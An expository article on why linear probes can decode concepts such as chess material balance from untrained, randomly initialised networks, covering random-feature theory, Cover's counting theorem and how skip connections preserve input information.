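# Linearly decodable concepts in untrained neural networks, and what they mean for probing

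## What a linear probe measures, and why untrained networks matter

A linear probe is a linear classifier or linear regression that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the network's input. If a probe on a chess-playing network can tell from that activity whether the side to move has more pieces, then that property, or concept, is linearly decodable from the network. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and researchers have applied them to image classifiers, game-playing systems and language models.

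Probes can decode some concepts just as well from an untrained network, whose weights are still random. A probe's success is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned a concept, though people usually take it as a sign of that. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a study of a molecule-generating network, reports that probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy of the same design. These scores are so close that the first can hardly reflect chemistry the network learned in training.

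### Layers, activations and random weights

A neural network turns an input, such as a chess position written as a list of numbers, into an output through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular input. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

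AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, gives an idea of the scale. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a version whose main body has 20 blocks, each of which they count as a layer. Every block puts out 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. From the second block on, the rule is

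z(new) = ReLU( z(old) + g(z(old)) ),

where z(old) is the previous block's output and g is the block's own computation. The bare z(old) inside the bracket is the skip connection: a path that adds a layer's input to its output, so that the input passes on beside whatever the layer computes.

Before training, a network's weights are usually drawn at random from a bell-shaped or uniform distribution, which is called random initialisation. Training then adjusts the weights in steps to improve the output; the AlphaZero runs that McGrath and colleagues examined took a million steps. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) write that when their chess agent has random weights, "it contains no knowledge". That is fair as a remark about skill, but an untrained network is still a definite function. Different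 positions produce different activations, and a probe can use those differences whether or not training produced them.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The procedure has changed little since. A researcher freezes the network, so that training the probe doesn't change it, and runs it on a large set of inputs. The researcher records the activations h at one layer and labels each input with the value of the concept. The probe is a set of weights W and an offset b that turn the activations into a prediction, Wh + b. When there are several classes to choose from, a softmax function converts these outputs into probabilities. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so the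 search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

McGrath and colleagues allow a concept to be any function of the input that a person can write down, from "has a pair of bishops" to the full evaluation by Stockfish, a conventional chess program. For concepts with a numerical value they fitted a linear regression on 100,000 positions from human games and scored it on 30,000 others. The score is R², the share of the concept's variance that the probe predicts:

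R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the probes were logistic regressions trained on balanced data, with accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A probe that is right 75 per cent of the time therefore scores 0.5.

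A probe that takes 16,384 activations as input can easily fit accidental patterns in its training examples. Scoring it on held-out data reveals this overfitting, and regularisation reduces it by penalising large weights during fitting. McGrath and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty), which drives most weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression, the other common choice, penalises the sum of the squared weights.

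The strength of the penalty can decide how a trained network compares with an untrained one. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, probed the vision model DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in synthetic scenes. With one fixed ridge penalty, the trained model reached an R² of 0.88 and the randomly initialised one 0.33. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, trying several strengths and keeping the one that predicted best on examples left out of the fit, the untrained model's R² rose to 0.66. The fixed penalty had affected the untrained model more because its activations vary less, so a good part of the apparent benefit of training came from the probe's settings.

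### Three claims behind one score

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method in language research, Belinkov (2021) states the usual inference: if the classifier does well, "we say that the model has learned information relevant for the property". That sentence contains at least three different claims, which need different evidence.

A good score on held-out data is enough to show that a concept is decodable, provided the data are sound and the score does not simply reflect the probe's own capacity. Researchers check the second condition with control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary.

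The stronger claim that training made the concept decodable requires comparing the probe's score with a baseline. The input baseline is the score of the same kind of probe on the network's raw input, and the untrained baseline is the score of the same probe on a randomly initialised network of the same architecture. The input baseline alone is not enough, because a network with random weights already transforms its input, often into a much longer list of numbers. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across untrained layers, with most of the improvement at the first ReLU. With only the input baseline, we would have wrongly credited training with this fourfold reduction in error. Belinkov reviews several language studies with random baselines and also concludes that a good deal of information can be decoded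 from random features alone.

A probe score cannot establish whether the network uses the concept, because the probe is a separate model fitted afterwards. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, discusses Jacqueline Harding's criterion that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information in it to perform its task. The natural test of use is to alter the activations and watch the output. Belinkov collects mixed results from such tests. Giulianelli and colleagues nudged a language model's activations in the direction indicated by a probe for grammatical number, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that a high probe score for a property did not necessarily mean that removing it would greatly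 reduce performance.

A trained network may rely heavily on a concept that was already decodable before training; the locations of the pieces on a chessboard must be an example. High probe accuracy on an untrained network therefore undercuts the claim that training made the concept decodable, but it doesn't show whether the trained network uses the concept.

### Accessible information

It is tempting to say that a probe shows whether information about a concept is present in a layer. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, shows why this cannot be quite right. If Y is computed from X, and Z is computed from Y alone, then

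I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, a layer that works only on the output of the layer before it cannot add information about the original input. It can pass information on or lose it. The facts that settle any chess concept are therefore all in the input already, and no amount of training will put more of them into layer ten.

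Yet probe scores improve with depth. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with skip connections, Alain and Bengio measured a probe error of 99 per cent on the input and 31 per cent after the last block of the trained network. To explain the difference, they compare a photograph of a lion on a screen with the same picture printed as raw computer code. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly only on the screen.

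Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the theorem to its uncomfortable end. On the mild assumption that no two sentences get identical activations, they proved that the activations of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved something close to that assumption for decoder-only transformers, the family to which most chatbots belong: with probability one, different prompts produce different activations at the last word, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. (The proof needs smooth activation functions. ReLU, which flattens every negative number to zero, falls outside it.)

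Together, the two results imply that an ideal probe, with unlimited power and unlimited data, would score the same on a trained transformer, an untrained one and the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and concede that such a probe would reveal facts about language but none about the network. They still recommend using the most powerful probe available to estimate information. In their view, the only thing left to study in the network is "ease of extraction", which they do not try to define.

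*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information as what a specified class of predictors can exploit. An encrypted message, for example, has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to an enemy who cannot break the code. Under suitable restrictions on the class of predictors, the measure becomes R². A linear probe's score is best understood as a measure of how accessible a concept is to a reader who can only take weighted sums. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same words, and adds that whether a concept is linearly accessible is separate from whether the rest of the network exploits that accessibility.

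Weighted sums are a sensible standard because the next layer of the network also begins with them, so it can compute anything a linear probe can recover in a single step. A layer can't add information about the network's input, but it can make the existing information more or less accessible, whether or not the layer has been trained.

### Three kinds of concept on a chessboard

Concepts differ in how much computation a layer must do before a linear probe can decode them, and chess shows this clearly. AlphaZero's input describes the current position with twelve 8-by-8 grids of zeros and ones, one for each type of piece on each side. Each of these 768 bits indicates whether a given type of piece, such as an enemy rook, is on a given square.

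Material balance is linear in this input. It is the weighted sum of one side's bits minus the same sum for the other side, with a pawn weighted 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A linear probe on the raw board can therefore reach an R² of 1 without any network, provided it can put weight on some 600 of the 768 bits. The rest are not needed, because pawns never stand on the end ranks and kings do not count. With a sparse penalty on their probe, McGrath and colleagues could predict each player's piece counts from the input and at every stage of training, but they could predict the difference in material only after training. They attributed this to the penalty, which confined the probe to a limited part of the input. So whether even a simple concept is decodable depends on the probe.

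Determining whether a side has both of its bishops takes slightly more computation. Let L be 1 if the side has a bishop on the light squares and D be 1 if it has one on the dark squares. Promotions aside, each is a sum of 32 input bits. The concept is the product L × D, a low-order combination because it multiplies input bits only two at a time. If the four cases are equally common, the best linear regression predicts −¼ + L/2 + D/2 and reaches an R² of two thirds. A linear classifier makes no mistakes, because it only has to check whether L + D exceeds 1.5. The concept "exactly one side still has its queen" also depends on two bits, but with the four cases again equally common, linear regression gets an R² of zero and no linear classifier can get more than three of the cases right.

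The unit ReLU(L + D − 1) removes the first difficulty. It equals 1 when both bishops are present and 0 otherwise, so a probe on a layer containing it needs only one weight. Training could produce such a unit, but a wide enough layer of random units might do nearly as well by chance.

Working out whether checkmate is available, by contrast, takes many steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. A rook on e1 attacks e8 only if the six squares between them are empty, so even this one line of attack depends on seven squares. For mate, the player must have a move that puts the king in check, with every square it could flee to covered or blocked and no capture or interposition that helps. Each of AlphaZero's layers combines only neighbouring squares, so following a bishop across the board takes several layers. McGrath and colleagues found that the accuracy of probes for a mate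 threat rose through the whole depth of the trained network.

The scale from linear concepts through low-order to many-step combinations ranks concepts by how much computation it takes to compute them exactly. A probe can do fairly well with less computation if something simple tends to accompany the concept. For example, a side with an extra queen is more likely to have a mate on the board, so a probe that detected only the extra queen would still do better than guessing. This may partly explain why Hammersborg and Strümke could detect mate threats as well as material advantage in one of their small-board agents before it had played a game. They tentatively attribute this result to the agent's skip connections and size.

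Which of these kinds of concept are linearly readable before any training, and is that because of the network's skip connections, width or depth?

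## Theory of network size: how random features make concepts linearly readable

A linear probe cannot decode the concept "exactly one side still has its queen" if its only inputs are whether each side has a queen. Adding a few random units usually makes the concept linearly decodable. Let x1 be +1 if White has a queen and −1 if not, and define x2 the same way for Black. The product x1x2 is then −1 when exactly one side has a queen and +1 otherwise. This pattern is XOR, short for exclusive or.

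A linear probe computes w1x1 + w2x2 + b and checks the sign. Its scores on (1, 1) and (−1, −1) sum to 2b, and so do its scores on (1, −1) and (−1, 1). To classify all four points correctly, it would need positive scores for the first pair and negative scores for the second, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative.

One nonlinear step is enough to fix this. The quantity |x1 + x2| is 2 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, so on these four points

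|x1 + x2| − 1 = x1x2.

An absolute value is the sum of two ReLU units, |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s). A probe on a layer that contains ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(−x1 − x2) can therefore compute the product x1x2 by adding those two activations and subtracting 1.

Those two units have weights chosen for the purpose. Three units with no special relation to the concept do just as well, for example u1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2), u2 = ReLU(x1 + 2x2) and u3 = ReLU(x1 − 2x2):

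| x1 | x2 | u1 | u2 | u3 | 4 + 4u1 − 5u2 − 3u3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last column is x1x2. A function on four points is a list of four numbers, and an intercept plus three units give four such lists. Unless the lists happen to be linearly dependent, every target, including XOR, is a weighted sum of them.

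Three random units can fail to make the concept linearly readable. If the weights come from a bell curve centered on zero and the units have no offsets, each unit is active on exactly one of the two points where the inputs agree and exactly one of the two where they differ. This gives four equally likely patterns. If all three units share a pattern, they output only zeros for one point from each class, and the probe cannot separate those two points. This happens with probability 4 × (1/4)³, or one in 16. With ten units, the probability falls to one in 262,144.

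### Kernels and the general result

The layer in this example is a set of random features: fixed, randomly drawn nonlinear functions of the input, on which only a linear readout is fitted. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, trace the idea to Radford Neal's work of the 1990s and credit Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht with developing it into a cheap approximation to kernel methods. A kernel κ(x, x′) is a measure of similarity between two inputs, and a kernel method predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to each training example. Rahimi and Recht started from the fact that many kernels are averages over random functions:

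κ(x, x′) = E[ ψ(x; ω) ψ(x′; ω) ],

where ω is a random draw of weights and ψ(x; ω) is the output of the unit with those weights. An average over a finite sample of units comes close to the full average, so a linear regression on enough random units behaves like a regression with the kernel. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) gives about 20,000 as a typical number of random features in practice, which is near the 16,384 activations of one AlphaZero layer.

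Every kernel comes with a space of functions that it can represent. A concept z belongs to that space if it is a weighted average over all possible units,

z(x) = E[ β(ω) ψ(x; ω) ],

for some weighting β with a finite mean square. Let B be the smallest root-mean-square weighting that works. B measures how hard the concept is for this kind of unit: a concept that resembles the typical unit has a small B, while one that requires large weights of opposite sign to cancel almost exactly has a large B.

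Kutluozen and colleagues apply this classical result to probing in their Proposition 1. Take k concepts, each with difficulty at most B, and a layer of N independently drawn units whose outputs never exceed K in size. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the weights, some linear readout predicts the concepts with a total mean squared error of at most ε, provided that

N ≥ k K² B² / (ε δ).

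In the proof, each concept is an average over all possible units, and the layer's N units are a random sample of them. A probe that gives unit i the weight β(ωᵢ)/N computes the sample average, whose expected squared error is at most K²B²/N. Summing these errors over the k concepts and applying Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, gives the bound. For one concept with a variance of 1, K = 1 and B = 10, a layer of 20,000 units is enough for an R² of 0.9 with 95 per cent probability. If B is 100, the same guarantee requires two million units.

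The proposition assumes a bounded set of inputs, a continuous kernel, and units that are independent and bounded. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly. A ReLU unit with Gaussian weights is unbounded, although the sampling argument needs only a finite variance. In deeper layers, all the units share the random layers beneath them, so they are independent only once those layers are fixed.

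The requirement of "sufficient width" matters more than these technicalities. The function space of ReLU units with random offsets contains every function on a finite set of distinct inputs. There are finitely many chess positions, so it contains "White can mate in one". The proposition therefore guarantees that a linear probe can read this concept from a wide enough random layer, but B may be so large that nobody could build one. Much smaller layers can be enough in easy cases, such as a simulation with just two underlying quantities, where Kutluozen and colleagues needed only about 100 untrained units. The proposition also establishes only that a good readout exists, not how many labelled positions a researcher would need to find it.

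Some concepts lie outside the function space. As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, a ReLU without an offset is a linear function plus an even one, since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and any weighted sum of such units has the same form. The product x1x2x3 of three independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, changes sign when all three inputs do, so it is uncorrelated with any even function. It is also uncorrelated with each input. A linear probe on one layer of these units therefore has an R² of zero for the product, however wide the layer is. Adding random offsets or a second random layer removes this limitation.

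Random features help a linear probe only if they are nonlinear, because the probe can already compute weighted sums of the input. Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, using the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections. They took one output from each of many freshly initialised networks, which makes the features independent, as the theory requires. With 3,072 features, as many as there are pixel values in a photograph, a linear classifier did better on the features than on the pixels for every network design they tried. Its accuracy kept rising as they added features. Random linear projections of the pixels did no better than the pixels, and adding more projections didn't help.

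### Cover's theorem: how much a probe can fit

A wide layer also helps a probe to fit labels that mean nothing at all. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact extent. Take p points in N dimensions in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to divide the points into two classes. The number of divisions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

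C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ].

Orhan (2014) proves this in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling that includes the new point. It extends to two if some boundary separating the old points passes through the new point, because tilting that boundary slightly can put the new point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, N−1) labellings extend to two. Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and repeating the step gives the formula.

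An intercept counts as one extra dimension. For the four XOR points, two inputs and an intercept make N = 3, and the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. The other two are XOR and XOR with the classes swapped. Three random units and an intercept make N = 4, so all 16 are separable.

Every labelling of p points in N dimensions is linearly separable when p is at most N. At p = 2N, exactly half are. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that when N is large, almost every labelling is separable slightly below p = 2N and almost none is slightly above it. He called two patterns per adjustable weight the natural capacity of a linear classifier. He also noted that the count applies to any fixed list of nonlinear measurements of the input, and a random layer is such a list. A probe on one AlphaZero layer has 16,385 weights,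 including the intercept. If the activations are in general position, it can separate any labelling of 16,385 board positions, even a random one, and half of all labellings of 32,770.

The formula doesn't depend on the concept or on new data, so it describes only whether a probe can fit its training examples. Proposition 1 concerns the error over the whole distribution of inputs, which a held-out score estimates. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows how much training and held-out accuracy can differ. The study trained probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "dog" and "building", on a trained image classifier, with 100 images per concept and no regularisation. Every probe separated its training images perfectly. By Cover's count, probes would also do so for arbitrary labels, because there were many more activations than images. On new images the probes averaged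 81 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50.

Cover explained why a perfect fit to the training points can be such poor evidence of how well a classifier will do on new ones. He called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the training points put it in different classes. For a typical separable labelling of twice as many points as weights, nearly every new point is ambiguous. McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions, or about six per weight. For a separable labelling at that ratio, Cover's formula still makes about 20 per cent of new points ambiguous. He set aside the facts that real classes form clusters and that training procedures tend to place the boundary midway between them, both of which help in practice.

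When many readouts fit the training data, regularisation determines which one is learned. A penalty on large weights favours readouts that use directions in which the activations vary strongly over those that depend on tiny differences between training examples. No readout can predict coin-toss labels on held-out positions better than chance, however wide the network is, so a high held-out score on an untrained network is evidence that the concept is decodable. Cover's theorem does not explain such a score.

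### How many random features a concept needs

XOR took three units when the two relevant inputs were the only ones, but it takes far more when they are among hundreds.

Suppose each of D independent inputs is +1 or −1, and every unit mixes all of them with random weights of typical size 1/√D. The two relevant inputs, x1 and x2, then contribute only 2/D of the variance of the unit's weighted sum. The unit's output still contains an x1x2 term, with a coefficient roughly proportional to w1w2, which is about 1/D. For a product of k inputs, the coefficient is about 1/D^(k/2), so the product contributes about 1/D^k of the output's variance. A probe must therefore combine roughly D^k units to recover the product. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) contains a lemma to the same effect, showing that random features are low-degree, with only small coefficients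 on products of many inputs.

Ghorbani and colleagues proved a sharp version for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions. If the number of random features lies clearly between D^ℓ and D^(ℓ+1), the best linear readout recovers the part of a concept that is a polynomial of degree ℓ or less, and practically nothing of the rest. As the layer widens, the error therefore falls in steps, with a long flat stretch before each new degree. The theorem holds for each concept, not just in the worst case, but strictly only as D grows without limit. In simulations with 20 to 100 input dimensions and a simple quadratic target, random features did no better than a constant prediction.

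They found the same staircase in the number of labelled examples. Even with infinitely many random features, a regression whose kernel treats all directions of the input alike cannot recover the degree-2 part of a concept from far fewer than D² examples.

Even linear concepts can require many random units to decode. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) considers units that compute random weighted sums with no nonlinearity. A probe on r such units can only form weightings of the input that lie in a random r-dimensional subspace. If there are D independent inputs of equal variance, the probe captures on average a fraction r/D of a given linear concept's variance, so with half as many units as inputs, about half the variance is lost.

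On the chessboard D is 768. *Random features and polynomial rules* (2024) compares the number of features with the exact number of ways to choose ℓ inputs out of D, and the same comparison for the 16,384 activations of one AlphaZero layer looks like this:

| Inputs combined | Combinations of 768 bits | Activations per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 21 |
| 2 | 294,528 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 75,202,816 | 0.0002 |

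The layer has ample room for linear concepts such as material balance, but its 16,384 activations are far fewer than the 294,528 pairs of bits, as are the 100,000 training positions. The constraint from the number of activations doesn't depend on any limit theorem, because a probe's prediction is a weighted sum of those activations and a constant. If the bits were independent and balanced, simple geometry would cap the R² averaged over all the pair products at 5.6 per cent.

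That cap applies equally to a trained layer, but training can use the available activations for the few combinations that matter, whereas random weights spread them evenly over all combinations. Ghorbani and colleagues give the extreme case of a concept that is the output of a single ReLU unit. A network with one trained unit can represent it exactly, and gradient descent can find the right weights, but random features leave an error that does not vanish at any of the widths their theorem covers.

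Convolution changes these counts. If each first-layer unit takes input only from a 3-by-3 block of squares, it mixes 108 bits instead of 768, so the trace of any one pair inside the block is about seven times stronger. Only 78,624 pairs of bits on different squares fit inside some block, which gives 0.21 activations per pair. The same 256 sets of weights are also applied at every square, so a probe that can recognise a pawn on one square protected by another pawn can repeat its readout weights across the board and, apart from edge effects, count all such pawns. The disadvantage is that no unit takes input from two pieces further apart, so a linear probe on that layer can learn only what nearby bits happen to reveal about their combination.

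A chess position has at most 32 pieces, so at most 32 of the 768 input bits are on, and no position contains more than 496 pairs of pieces. Many possible pairs rarely occur in real games, so a probe loses little by missing them. Ghorbani and colleagues hope that, for data close to a low-dimensional subspace, the required network size depends on the subspace's dimension, but they do not prove this in that paper.

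On the other hand, a combination of two rare bits is harder to predict from the bits themselves. If two independent bits are each on with probability q, a linear regression on them predicts their product with

R² = 2q / (1 + q).

This is two thirds for q = 1/2, as found earlier for the pair of bishops, and 8 per cent for q = 1/24, the average for a full board. The theorems do not cover convolution or chess positions, so all these counts are only a guide to orders of magnitude.

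For many-step concepts, an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough. Whether a rook on e1 attacks e8 depends on seven squares, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose seven of the 768 bits. Any random layer could cover only a negligible share of these combinations. This strengthens the case that Hammersborg and Strümke's probes detected mate threats in an untrained agent through simpler, correlated features.

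### Why random networks favour simple functions

The faint traces of high-order products are part of a wider tendency. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined the functions that networks with random weights compute. They evaluated each network with two inputs and one output on a grid of points, which turns its function into a grey-scale picture. They measured the picture's complexity by the frequencies of the waves needed to compose it, by the order of the polynomials needed, and by how well a standard compression algorithm could shrink it. The three measures agreed closely.

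Almost every random ReLU network produced a smooth, simple picture. ReLU networks can also represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, which a random draw is very unlikely to produce. The pictures stayed simple even with greater depth or larger weights, partly because ReLU has no built-in scale. Multiplying all of a unit's weights and its offset by ten makes its output ten times larger but leaves the shape the same. In a unit based on the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve, larger weights turn the gentle slope into a sharp step. With hyperbolic tangent, sine and Gaussian functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size.

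Simplicity therefore depends on the network's design. Teney and colleagues built a network from waves of all frequencies, weighted equally. With random weights, it produced images that looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was useless in practice. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of transformers do, also raised complexity, but random transformers still tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

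Width had no effect on complexity in these experiments. Teney and colleagues measured the network's own output, which sums the units with random weights, so their contributions average out. This is consistent with the results above about wide layers, because a probe sums the same units with weights fitted to a concept. A wider layer gives the probe more simple units to choose from, and a well-chosen sum of many units can be more complex than any one of them. A more complex sum needs a larger B, and therefore a wider layer.

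The evidence for smoothness comes mostly from networks with very few inputs. The supplement to *Neural Redshift* explains that the wave and polynomial measures required too much computation for more than two inputs, far fewer than 768. It also cites earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who found a similar preference for simple functions in random ReLU networks with binary inputs and outputs. Given these findings and the results on low-degree features, it is reasonable to expect that in an untrained network linear concepts are easy to read, low-order combinations are partly readable, and intricate combinations are readable only through simpler correlates.

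Skip connections strengthened the preference for simplicity more than most other components did. When Teney and colleagues added them, complexity fell to some of the lowest levels they observed, for every activation function and depth. They attribute this to the path that skip connections provide around the nonlinear layers.

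## Theory of skip connections: how the input survives random layers

We can find out how much of the input a skip connection carries past the nonlinear layers by passing two inputs, such as two chess positions, through an untrained network and comparing their activations at each layer. If the activations for all positions become nearly the same, there is little difference between them for a linear probe to use.

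The correlation ρ measures how similar a layer's responses to two inputs are. Each input gives a list of the weighted sums that the layer's units compute before the ReLU. ρ is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their Euclidean norms. It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the lists are orthogonal.

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) introduced a way to calculate how the correlation ρ changes with depth in very wide networks. Each weighted sum adds many independent random contributions, so the sums follow a bell curve. The correlation at each layer then depends only on its value at the previous layer, and is nearly the same for every draw of the weights.

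### A plain network

Suppose that each layer applies the ReLU and then multiplies by fresh random weights with a mean of zero and a variance of 2/N, where N is the number of units. The 2 makes up for the half of the squared size that the ReLU removes, so the activations neither grow nor shrink on average. A correlation of ρ becomes

f(ρ) = [ √(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) ] / π.

Two unrelated inputs start with ρ = 0, and one layer raises their correlation to f(0) = 1/π, or about 0.32. They become more alike because ReLU outputs are never negative, so even two unrelated lists of outputs share a positive average. Each further layer adds to this shared part. The correlation reaches 0.74 after five layers, 0.87 after ten and 0.95 after 20.

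Progress towards 1 slows down along the way. Write ε for the remaining difference, 1 − ρ. When ε is small, one layer reduces it by about 0.30 × ε^(3/2), so 1/√ε grows by about 0.15 per layer. After l layers this gives

1 − ρ ≈ 9π²/(2l²) ≈ 44/l²,

the rate that Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, proved for large l. Inputs that start close together lose less. Two chess positions with all 32 pieces on the board that differ by one quiet move share 31 of their 32 active bits, a correlation of 0.969. After 20 layers it is still only 0.987.

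Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues checked this rule against simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) and found close agreement. They conclude that deep random ReLU networks lose the information that distinguishes inputs even with the best choice of weights. They use "information" to mean differences in correlation, which become small but don't vanish.

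Other choices of weights are much worse. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed that the slope of the correlation rule at ρ = 1 determines which of two phases a network is in. A slope below 1 gives an ordered phase, where all inputs converge exponentially fast. A slope above 1 gives a chaotic phase, where even very similar inputs move apart until every pair is about equally different. Neither phase is good for a probe, since a readout fitted on some positions can only generalise if similar positions have similar activations. A ReLU network with weight variance 2/N and no random offsets lies exactly on the boundary between the phases, called the edge of chaos.

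Software defaults can move an untrained network off this boundary. By default, PyTorch draws an ordinary layer's weights with a variance of 1/(3N), a sixth of the value above. The squared size of the signal then falls sixfold with each layer, until most of it comes from the random offsets, which are the same for every input. After that, the differences between inputs also shrink about sixfold per layer. A plain untrained baseline may therefore score badly because of a default setting, however good its architecture is.

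Smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent preserve differences between inputs through more layers. Hayou and colleagues found that, on the edge of chaos, 1 − ρ falls only as 1/l for these functions, among which they include SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) casts doubt on how far this advantage extends to SiLU and to GELU, which many transformers use. With either function, small signals are unstable, and activations in a deep network drift towards large values, where both functions behave like ReLU.

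### Adding the skip connection

Now let each layer add its result to its input,

x(l+1) = x(l) + αF(x(l)),

where F applies the ReLU and random weights as before, and α sets the strength of this branch. The new weights have a mean of zero and are independent of x(l), so the products between x(l) and F(x(l)) cancel on average. If the squared size of x(l) is q, the squared size of x(l+1) is therefore q + α²q. By the same reasoning, the sum of products for two inputs goes from qρ to qρ + α²qf(ρ). Dividing the second by the first gives

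ρ(l+1) = [ ρ(l) + α²f(ρ(l)) ] / (1 + α²).

The new correlation is a weighted average of the old one and the one that a plain layer would produce. Starting again from two unrelated inputs, the three kinds of network compare as follows, where L is the total number of layers:

| Layers | No skip connection | α = 1 | α² = 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.736 | 0.515 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.708 | 0.24 |
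| 20 | 0.948 | 0.858 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.988 | 0.960 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.25 |

With α = 1, the network reaches a given correlation at about twice the depth that the plain network does. Hayou and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network on the edge of chaos, skip connections of this strength only delay the convergence, because they change just the constant in the 1/l² law.

Yang and Schoenholz (2017) showed in *Mean Field Residual Networks* that skip connections replace exponential convergence with much slower polynomial convergence, which preserves the geometry of the inputs over many layers. That contrast holds for the hyperbolic tangent networks they compared, but a ReLU network with variance-preserving weights converges polynomially even without skip connections. They also note that their analysis leaves out convolution and batch normalisation.

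Weakening the branch with depth, so that α² = 1/L, keeps the correlation of two unrelated inputs from exceeding about 0.254, however deep the network is. Hayou, Clerico and colleagues (2020), in *Stable ResNet*, proved that with this scaling an infinitely wide network can still represent any continuous function of its input at unlimited depth, whereas without scaling it converges to a constant. *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (2022) found in simulations that the correlations also stay away from 1 at ordinary widths. But the network's designer has to choose the scaling, and *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) reports strong evidence that α should depend on depth but no consensus on how.

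A plain network could in principle carry its input forward as well as a network with skip connections. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand, 2025) shows that a plain layer of twice the width, followed by a linear layer, can reproduce a block with a skip connection. Half of the wide layer's units have to pass on the input, scaled down so far that the activation function acts on it almost linearly. Random weights are extremely unlikely to produce this arrangement, whereas a skip connection passes on the input from the start.

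### How much of the input is left

Each layer multiplies the squared size of the running sum by 1 + α², while the original x(0) remains inside the sum at its original size. After L layers its share of the squared size is therefore

(1 + α²)^(−L).

For α² = 1/L, this is 0.38 at 20 layers and approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, in very deep networks. For α = 1 and 20 layers, it is 1 in 1,048,576.

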